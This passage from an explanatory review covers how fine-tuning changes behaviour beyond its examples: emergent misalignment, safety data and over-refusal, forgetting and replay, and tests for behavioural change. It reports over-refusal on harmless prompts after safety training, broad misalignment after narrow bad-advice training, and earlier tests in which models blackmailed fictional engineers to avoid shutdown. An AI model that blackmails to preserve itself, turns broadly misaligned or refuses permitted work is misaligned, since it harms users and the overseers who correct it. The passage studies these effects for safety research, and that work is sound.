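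Real models seem to have something like z. Nadaf had a model read the same responses after two different descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal state differed between the two. The differences lay in similar directions for four unrelated domains, even before fine-tuning on bad advice. Removing these directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this doesn't show that it could have learned that behaviour without the trait. All these results come from one model.

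Researchers still disagree about why training favours the broad change. Nadaf contrasts two accounts. In one, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who is speaking. In the other, training happens to change directions that serve the narrow task and also affect other behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one. In the simple model above, the broad solution also requires a weight change with only a tenth of the squared length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open, because researchers have tested each account on different data and models.

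We can predict how far a trait spreads better than we can explain it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same trait in others. For each pair of domains, the results from all five models lay close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

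Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, training rates of 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to rates of about 10%, 31% and 61% in the other domain.

Training for less time or at a lower learning rate mostly moves the model along this line. The trait spreads less, mainly because the model also learns less of it in the training domain. LoRA and weight decay, which both restrict changes to the weights, altered the slope β by at most 0.13 in the model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined most closely. Training only the last three layers changed the slope more. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Sycophancy was about as common outside the training domain as inside it, whichever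 layers they trained.

The line was less reliable for a model that wasn't used to fit it. For unsafe advice, it typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in such a model's results, compared with 94% for sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only undesirable traits, so we don't know whether caution or readiness to refuse spreads in a similar way.

Larger models don't seem protected from this kind of spread. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker OpenAI models, and they cite a study of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in which misalignment rose with size in two of three families. One possible reason is that more capable models better represent what different behaviours have in common.

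### When developers want behaviour to spread

Developers can also intend safety training to change behaviour in situations that its examples don't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Developers can't write a training example for every such situation, so they rely on good behaviour carrying over from the situations they do cover.

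Developers can also try to steer how fine-tuning affects other behaviours. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave, before starting alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents. The side effects of a safety dataset therefore depend partly on what the model learned before fine-tuning, so a developer can't predict them from the dataset alone.

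Safety training can have useful effects beyond its examples, so not every untargeted change should count as damage. But someone who defends safety training on these grounds can't also claim that it leaves everything outside its examples unchanged. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for harassment probably also wants it to refuse requests for weapons, while still explaining how to blow up a balloon. If the training had no effect on other requests, the chatbot would still answer the balloon question, but it would be no more likely to refuse the request for weapons.

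## Does more data reduce interference in language models?

More data reduces interference if it covers the tasks and behaviours the developer wants to preserve. Adding data for the new task alone usually increases forgetting, and adding pretraining data can make a small model easier to damage later.

Chen and Gao's theorem doesn't distinguish these cases, because it assumes that the data for every task grow together. In practice, a developer can change each amount separately, by collecting more refusals, mixing more ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, or starting from a base model trained on more text.

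### More fine-tuning data

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used LoRA to train the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on either general instructions or recent news articles. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's choice of next token on Wikipedia text. Forgetting kept rising with more training steps, though ever more slowly. It also rose as the loss on the new data fell. For the general instructions, the relationship was approximately

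forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss

Lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 therefore added about 0.17 to forgetting. The relationship was about the same regardless of how many weights Kalajdzievski trained, so stopping early or training fewer weights reduced forgetting only by reducing what the model learned. But the runs lasted just 260 steps and included no replay.

Average scores understated the change. After 200 steps on the general instructions, accuracy on a set of reasoning questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as before to only 67.2% of them.

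Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, such as maths problems, emails and Wikipedia articles. They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and measured how much the loss on pretraining text rose. Without replay, the increase closely followed

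A × D^β / N^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other values depend on the kind of text. For maths problems, β is 0.44 and α is 0.74. Doubling the fine-tuning data therefore multiplies the first term by 1.36, while doubling the size of the model divides it by 1.67. Wikipedia is more like the pretraining text, and doubling the amount of it multiplies the first term by only 1.07. The table shows the first term for maths, calculated from the coefficients that Bethune and colleagues report.

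| Parameters | 300,000 tokens | 3 million tokens | 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| 334 million | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The constant E is about 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one at the end of pretraining, which would raise the loss slightly even if the new data were more pretraining text.

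In these runs, more fine-tuning data increases forgetting because the model can train for longer before it starts to overfit, and so moves further from its starting point. Published models show a less regular pattern. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 of them with the checkpoints they came from. Chat models trained further on a small set of reasoning examples forgot little. With large sets the results were mixed, and no single factor explained them.

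### More safety examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each mixture. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's responses much less harmful. Even 2,000 changed its scores on three standard benchmarks by less than half a point. But with 2,000, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest.

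A newer experiment suggests that the effect of adding safety data depends on how the safety responses are worded. Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 for each response format. The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that two of the models answered.

| Safety examples | Llama: refusal only | Llama: explanation only | Llama: both | Qwen: refusal only | Qwen: explanation only | Qwen: both |
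|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 | 31 | 65 | 37 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 | 28 | 66 | 39 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 | 24 | 55 | 36 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 70 | 35 | 20 | 54 | 34 |

When trained on bare refusals, Llama answered a third as many harmless prompts after 2,048 examples as after 256. The extra examples could add little safety because the model already refused nearly all harmful prompts. With explanations alone, the same increase in data reduced harmful answers on one test from 6% to zero and barely affected harmless requests. But Qwen lost 11 points with explanations alone, so this format doesn't always prevent the problem.

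The experiment doesn't fully separate the amount of safety data from its share. If the number of ordinary instructions stayed at 1,024, the safety share rose from 20% to 67%.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers an explanation for why over-refusal appears early in fine-tuning. Training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt that affects the network in a similar way. Harmless prompts that look harmful affect the network much as harmful ones do, and this similarity persists as training continues. Adding only more harmful prompts therefore keeps pushing the model towards refusing both kinds.

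Changing the content of the safety examples can reduce over-refusal even if their number stays the same. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes replacing ordinary safety examples, a tenth at a time, with ones in which the model first reflects on the request. Over-refusal fell steadily as the share of these examples rose, with no loss of safety or general performance.

### More data for everything else

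Replay gives earlier tasks a share of the new training data. Even a small share can be enough. When a fraction p of the fine-tuning data is pretraining text, Bethune and colleagues replace N in their formula with

(1 + Bp) × N

so replay has the same effect on forgetting as using a larger model. For maths problems B is 9,135, and mixing in 1% of pretraining text is equivalent to making the model 92 times larger. It reduces the largest value in the maths table from 1.76 to 0.06. For Wikipedia B is only 287, and 1% is equivalent to a model about four times larger. The replay barely affected how well the models learned the new text.

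In one run, 1% was only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text by the time the model had learned the new data best. But the replay text has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues limited the amount available, long fine-tuning runs repeated it many times, and the model overfitted to it and forgot more of the rest of the pretraining data.

In the formula, if replay stays at 1% and fine-tuning data grows a hundredfold, the first term for maths still grows by a factor of 7.6. Forgetting therefore increases even though every task keeps its share and the total grows, as the theorem requires. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because forgetting is measured against the model before fine-tuning. But we can't use the theorem to predict forgetting, even when replay satisfies its requirement about shares.

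Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied what to do when the original data is unavailable. Their training objective is

loss on the new task + λ × replay loss

where λ sets the strength of the replay. They tested two kinds of replay loss. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the replay text. The other is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on that text. Suppose the original model continues a sentence with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the fine-tuned model gives each a probability of 50%. The KL divergence is then

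0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

This KL penalty is zero only if the fine-tuned model keeps the original probabilities. It applies to text from outside the new task, whereas the KL penalty in reinforcement learning usually applies to the model's responses to the new training prompts.

If the original model generates the replay text, the two replay losses push the weights in the same direction on average. The next-token loss is noisier because it uses only the token the model sampled at each position, not its probabilities for every possible token.

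Marek and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model that learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the last three digits. Without replay, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When the training data included examples the model had generated before each new task, accuracy on the earlier tasks did not fall.

They then pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but raised its loss on general text. With LoRA, the model learned less of the mathematics and its loss on general text rose more. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, which worked as well on text the model had generated as on real pretraining text. The next-token loss worked almost as well as the KL penalty.

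In their largest experiment, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, on about 200,000 examples. A chat model normally needs a prompt, but a representative set of prompts is hard to collect, so they gave the model only the marker that begins a text. It produced passages like those in pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. When they trained with a KL penalty on this text, average accuracy on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly fell.

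The KL penalty worked equally well on another developer's pretraining text, but the next-token loss on that text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss made the model learn another new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only required it to keep its existing predictions.

These results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning causes more forgetting than necessary. However, neither of the larger experiments involved safety training, and both measured only loss or benchmark accuracy. Llama's replay text consisted of documents, not conversations, so a company that wants its chatbot to stay patient with angry customers may need to replay conversations with them.

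For over-refusal, the choice of examples can matter far more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two sets of harmless examples for mixing into safety training. One had about 22,000 general instructions, and the other had 248 examples built around features of harmful prompts that trigger refusals. The general instructions left strong over-refusal, while the smaller set gave a much better balance between safety and helpfulness. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even reports that adding clean data strengthened the effect of bad fine-tuning data in small models.

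### More pretraining data

Replay works only if the model has room for both the old and the new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on either 20 or 17,000 tokens per parameter. By those estimates, the model can store 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token of text at the lower ratio and only about 0.0001 to 0.0002 at the higher one.

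They then fine-tuned both models on Spanish, with a KL penalty to preserve their English. The model with less pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other model was close to its capacity, so it could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Strengthening the penalty changed the balance between the two languages but couldn't remove the trade-off.

Longer pretraining also makes a model better before fine-tuning, so more forgetting doesn't necessarily leave it worse overall. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases in which it did. They fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens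 did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a reasoning benchmark than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

The checkpoints came from one pretraining run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of data. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch. When they added random noise of the same size to the weights, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, which they call progressive sensitivity.

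Their theory explains it with a linear network that learns one feature at a time. Suppose a feature should have strength 1 for the pretraining task and 3 for the fine-tuning task. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, its strength stays at 0 even during fine-tuning, and its squared error on the pretraining task is (0 − 1)² = 1. If the network learns the feature during pretraining, fine-tuning moves the strength from 1 to 3, and the error becomes (3 − 1)² = 4. The network with more pretraining therefore does better on the pretraining task before fine-tuning and worse afterwards.

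A penalty for moving away from the starting value reduces interference but also limits learning of the new task. If the penalty has the same weight as the fine-tuning error, the strength ends at 2. The error on the pretraining task falls from 4 to 1, but the error on the new task rises from 0 to 1. Springer and colleagues similarly found that a lower learning rate could protect earlier abilities, but that the model then learned less.

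These findings weaken step 3 of the argument from the theorem, which relies on the enormous amount of data used to train large models. Nearly all of it is pretraining data. If later training doesn't include more pretraining data, a long pretraining run can leave the model with more to forget and make it more sensitive to changes in its weights.

### More data for several tasks at once

Increasing the data for every task comes closest to what the theorem describes. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, trained LLaMA models on maths, code and general conversation, either separately or together. The amount of data ranged from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. Joint training generally did better than separate training when data was scarce and worse when data was plentiful. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the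 advantage shifted to separate training between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data.

This resembles the example with one shared weight, where another task's data first helps and later hurts. The results cover only three datasets, each at a few fractions of its full size, so we can't tell whether the harm would persist with more data or fade as it does in the theorem.

Interference also depended on which tasks were combined. When the training set included all the maths and code data, adding more conversations had little effect on maths scores but made coding scores fluctuate. Dong and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to code in the conversations that differed in format from the coding dataset. Tasks that partly overlap may therefore interfere more than tasks with little in common.

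Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured interaction between languages during pretraining. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a target language, and another on equal parts of the target and a second language. The second language's score is

2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss) / 42 billion

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language, the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion tokens in total, the score is 0.5, which means the second language helped. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, which means the second language interfered.

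Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets. But on average languages interfered with each other, with mean scores of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. The language of a text is usually obvious, so ambiguous prompts can't explain most of this interference. Longpre and colleagues link the harm from adding languages to limited model capacity, and found that the harm shrank as models grew.

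### How much capacity is enough?

No experiment gives a single capacity at which interference stops. In the overtraining study, fine-tuning problems appeared in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens (2,500 per parameter), but not in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion (about 430 per parameter). If the same ratio applied, the larger model would reach the threshold at 17.5 trillion tokens, but Springer and colleagues did not test this. Marek and colleagues note that some small models now train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so ratios this high are realistic.

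Size has a less consistent effect in models that people use. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tended to forget less after instruction tuning, whereas *CapTrack* found no consistent trend. In a direct comparison, Marek and colleagues found that replay reduced forgetting much more than greater size did, but most of their models had at most 46 million parameters.

Capacity is probably a smaller obstacle for safety training than for learning a language. If a company adds 10,000 safety examples and the model has to store 1,000 bits for each, the total is 10 million bits, at most half a percent of the 2 to 4 billion bits that a model with 1 billion parameters can hold. A nearly full model would still lose some stored information, but not much. If its other behaviours change a lot, the more likely cause is that the training data didn't include them.

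Capacity by itself does not prevent over-refusal either. In Kim and Kim's tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on bare refusals, ten percentage points less than the 8-billion-parameter version. After training on explanations alone, it answered 75%, four points more than the smaller model.

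## How can a developer test whether a behaviour is unaffected?

A developer can show that a behaviour has changed by less than a chosen amount on a particular kind of prompt, but no test can show that it hasn't changed at all. Testing a list of behaviours also gives no assurance about behaviours left off the list.

### Showing that a change is too small to matter

Suppose a company asks its chatbot the same 1,000 questions before and after a safety update. The chatbot gets 800 right before the update and 790 after it, with 25 answers changing from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 2.04 percentage points to a rise of 0.04, so the results fit a two-point fall just as well as they fit no change. The company might still report "no significant difference", because if the update had no real effect on accuracy, chance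 would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, which is above the usual cut-off of 5%.

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes this mistake as common across the sciences. A non-significant result means only that the researchers lack evidence of a difference, possibly because they tested too few cases.

Equivalence testing requires evidence that nothing important changed. The developer first sets the largest acceptable change, called the margin, and then has to show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the margin on the smallest effect anyone would care about. In the example, the update fails with a margin of two points and passes with a margin of three. For a capability, only the limit on losses matters, but for a behaviour such as refusal, the interval has to lie within both limits.

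A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean puzzles, with an equivalence margin of ten points. Four of the 12 models it tested for equivalence had detectable gaps between the languages, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all 12 passed. A 4.8-point gap would have failed with a three-point margin.

Because so much depends on the margin, a developer shouldn't choose it after seeing the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data support. For the chatbot this is

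size of the observed change + 1.645 × its standard error

or 1 + 1.04 = 2.04 points, and readers can decide for themselves whether that is small enough.

Developers rarely do any of this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precise weights to save memory) performs as well as the original. None included a numerical margin set in advance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

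### How many questions a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

7.85 × V / δ²

questions, where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. If each model answers its own set of questions and both are about 80% accurate, V is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Detecting a one-point fall then takes about 25,000 questions per model.

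Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the variance, V. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the models are equally accurate, V is the share of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If 4% of answers flip, V is 0.04 and the developer needs about 3,100 questions. The flip rate differs between updates, so the number of questions needed does too.

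The same formula gives the sample size for an equivalence test, with δ as the margin and a different constant. The constant is 6.18 for showing that a score hasn't fallen by more than δ, and 8.56 for showing that it hasn't moved by more than δ in either direction. The table gives the number of questions needed at a flip rate of 4%. Its last two rows assume that the update has no real effect on the average score.

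| Aim | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a change of this size | 780 | 3,100 | 12,600 |
| Rule out a larger fall | 620 | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| Rule out a larger change either way | 860 | 3,400 | 13,700 |

If the update lowers the score by half a point, ruling out a one-point fall takes about 9,900 questions instead of 2,500, because the true value is closer to the limit. Singh's published tables use the smaller constant for the two-sided test, so with those sample sizes an update with no effect would pass about 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

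Testing many behaviours requires more questions for each. If 20 independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless update, the update has about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising that to 80% takes about twice as many questions per behaviour. Pooling the tests into one average would require fewer questions, but Kübler and colleagues found that a pooled test works best when a loss is spread across benchmarks, and that a test based on the worst benchmark is better at finding a loss confined to one.

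Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a model fails each prompt with probability p, it passes all 1,000 independent prompts with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so a perfect score on 1,000 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This limit holds only if the prompts are a random sample of those users will send.

### Gains and losses that cancel

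An equivalence test on average accuracy can pass even if many individual answers have changed. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that flipped was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

Post-training has a similar effect. Harmon and colleagues counted the questions that models got right before a training stage and wrong after it, and the reverse. Lucky guesses cause some of these flips on multiple-choice tests, so the researchers subtracted the number expected by chance. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after training, and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. About 13% of its answers before training would be lucky guesses. It would get 40% of those wrong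 after training, so about 5% of all its answers would go from right to wrong by chance.

The table gives some of their results for instruction tuning, in percent of questions after this correction.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B lost | Qwen2.5-7B gained | Llama-3.1-8B lost | Llama-3.1-8B gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 8.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Maths | 4.2 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| General knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
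| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 3.9 |

For Llama, the gains and losses nearly cancel overall, although the answers to about a fifth of the questions changed. Gains in maths hide a large loss on the "culture" questions, which are about sports and film recommendations. Some answers may have changed because of the prompt rather than lost knowledge, since Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples and the tuned models only instructions. The training was also general instruction tuning, so the numbers don't measure the effect of safety data.

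Some scores flip even when nobody changes the model. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same settings, and 1.3% of its scores flipped because of tiny rounding differences. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. A developer should therefore run the original model twice to get a baseline, then compare it with the flips that appear after the update.

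Kübler and colleagues argue that a high flip rate isn't evidence of a worse model. One compressed Llama flipped on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped on 9.0% and was 0.8 points less accurate. This is a good argument about whether a model got worse, but flips are still changes in behaviour, so the first model was affected even though its accuracy didn't fall.

### When the scores are wrong

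Asking more questions narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct faulty scoring. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its written solutions to maths problems, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

A language model used as a judge can make errors that depend on the update. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. A judge called Llama Guard rated 27% of the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses harmful, and 49% after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions. But fine-tuning had also made the model less coherent. It often replied to the unsafe prompts with a single letter, as if they were multiple-choice questions too, and Llama Guard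 labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

Suppose 5% of responses are truly harmful both before and after an update, and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses before the update and 10% after it, the measured rate rises from about 6% to 14.5%. Testing more prompts would not correct this error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of responses alongside their safety. It would also help to have people check a random sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them.

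The choice of prompts can reverse the conclusion. After training on maths, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less harmful than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and more harmful on another.

### Was it the safety data?

Even a well-measured change may not be caused by the safety examples. In the same experiments, training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths lowered its rate of harmful responses from 27% to 8.5%. If a company had mixed refusals into that maths data, it could easily have credited the refusals with the improvement.

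To separate the causes, a developer needs at least two control runs. One repeats the training without the safety examples. The other replaces them with neutral examples of about the same number and length, so that the model trains for just as long. Here are some invented results for a chatbot:

| Model | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96% |
| Ordinary examples only | 93% |
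| Ordinary and neutral examples | 92% |
| Ordinary and safety examples | 88% |

The score falls eight points between the first and last rows, but the best estimate of the effect of the safety content is four points. Three of the eight points are also lost without any safety examples, and a fourth is lost when neutral examples take their place. However, neutral data is never neutral in every respect. If the refusals are all one sentence long, the neutral answers should be too, or the developer can't tell whether the model learned to be cautious or just to answer briefly.

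Each kind of run also needs several random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), two runs of one network design that differed only in their seed had significantly different losses. More test questions don't reduce this variation. If scores from runs on the same data have a standard deviation of one point, showing that the safety data changes the score by less than one point on average would take about 18 runs with it and 18 without it, even with unlimited questions.

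Few developers could afford that for a large model. They need only one run to find out whether the model they plan to release differs from the previous one. They would need the extra runs to find out why it differs and whether the next update is likely to have the same effect.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* also shows that its test could detect a difference, because it measured one design whose loss was clearly different from that of the designs it found equivalent. A company could do the same by training one chatbot to be slightly too cautious and confirming that it fails the test.

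### Behaviours that nobody listed

All of these tests measure behaviours that someone chose in advance, so they would probably miss a change that no one expected, such as a change in how often the model mentions goblins.

A broader test compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with a betting game. Both models respond to the same prompts, and a program scores each response for a property such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores to tell the models apart and bets on the next ones, starting with a stake of 1. If the models behave alike, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a change. In the paper's experiments, a few hundred prompts were often enough to detect that fine-tuning had removed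 a model's safety training.

The test can allow for a small tolerated change, but passing it doesn't establish equivalence, because the stake may not have had time to grow. Someone still has to choose what to score. Because the test compares the two overall distributions, it can also miss changes that cancel out, such as a chatbot becoming ruder about cooking and more polite about travel by the same amount.

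Token probabilities contain more information than scores. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose probabilities fine-tuning changed most, and finds that they can reveal what a model was trained to do even on unrelated text. In principle, probabilities can also limit how much any behaviour has changed, including one that nobody has thought of. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of response can't have changed by more than

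√(KL divergence / 2)

In the earlier example, where a model's probability of continuing with "yes" fell from 70% to 50%, the KL divergence was 0.082, which limits the change to 20.3 points, barely more than the actual 20. But the limit is hard to use for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. To guarantee a change of at most one point, the total has to stay below 0.0002, which for a response of 300 tokens is less than a millionth per token. Real fine-tuning is likely to exceed that. The guarantee would also cover only prompts like the ones the developer sampled.

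Researchers can also compare the models' internal states, a method called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that, unlike a behavioural test, this doesn't require knowing what to look for. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a common set of internal features for two models, showing which features only one of them uses. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that earlier crosscoders struggled with narrow fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model's behaviour. Their version gives more weight to directions that differ between the models, and it found features that caused the new behaviour in ten models with planted changes.

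Comparisons of a model's internals need controls too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself is difficult. One remedy is to train the feature-finding network in stages, changing only the text in one stage and only the model in another. This helps separate features that reflect the new text from those that reflect the changed model.

These methods can find differences that nobody was looking for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two of them and found previously undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. Both methods also identified a Qwen model that researchers had trained to give harmful advice. Neither detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, although they found some real side effects of that training. A company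 can follow up any difference these methods find by writing new prompts and running an equivalence test on them, but it can't conclude that nothing changed if they find no differences.
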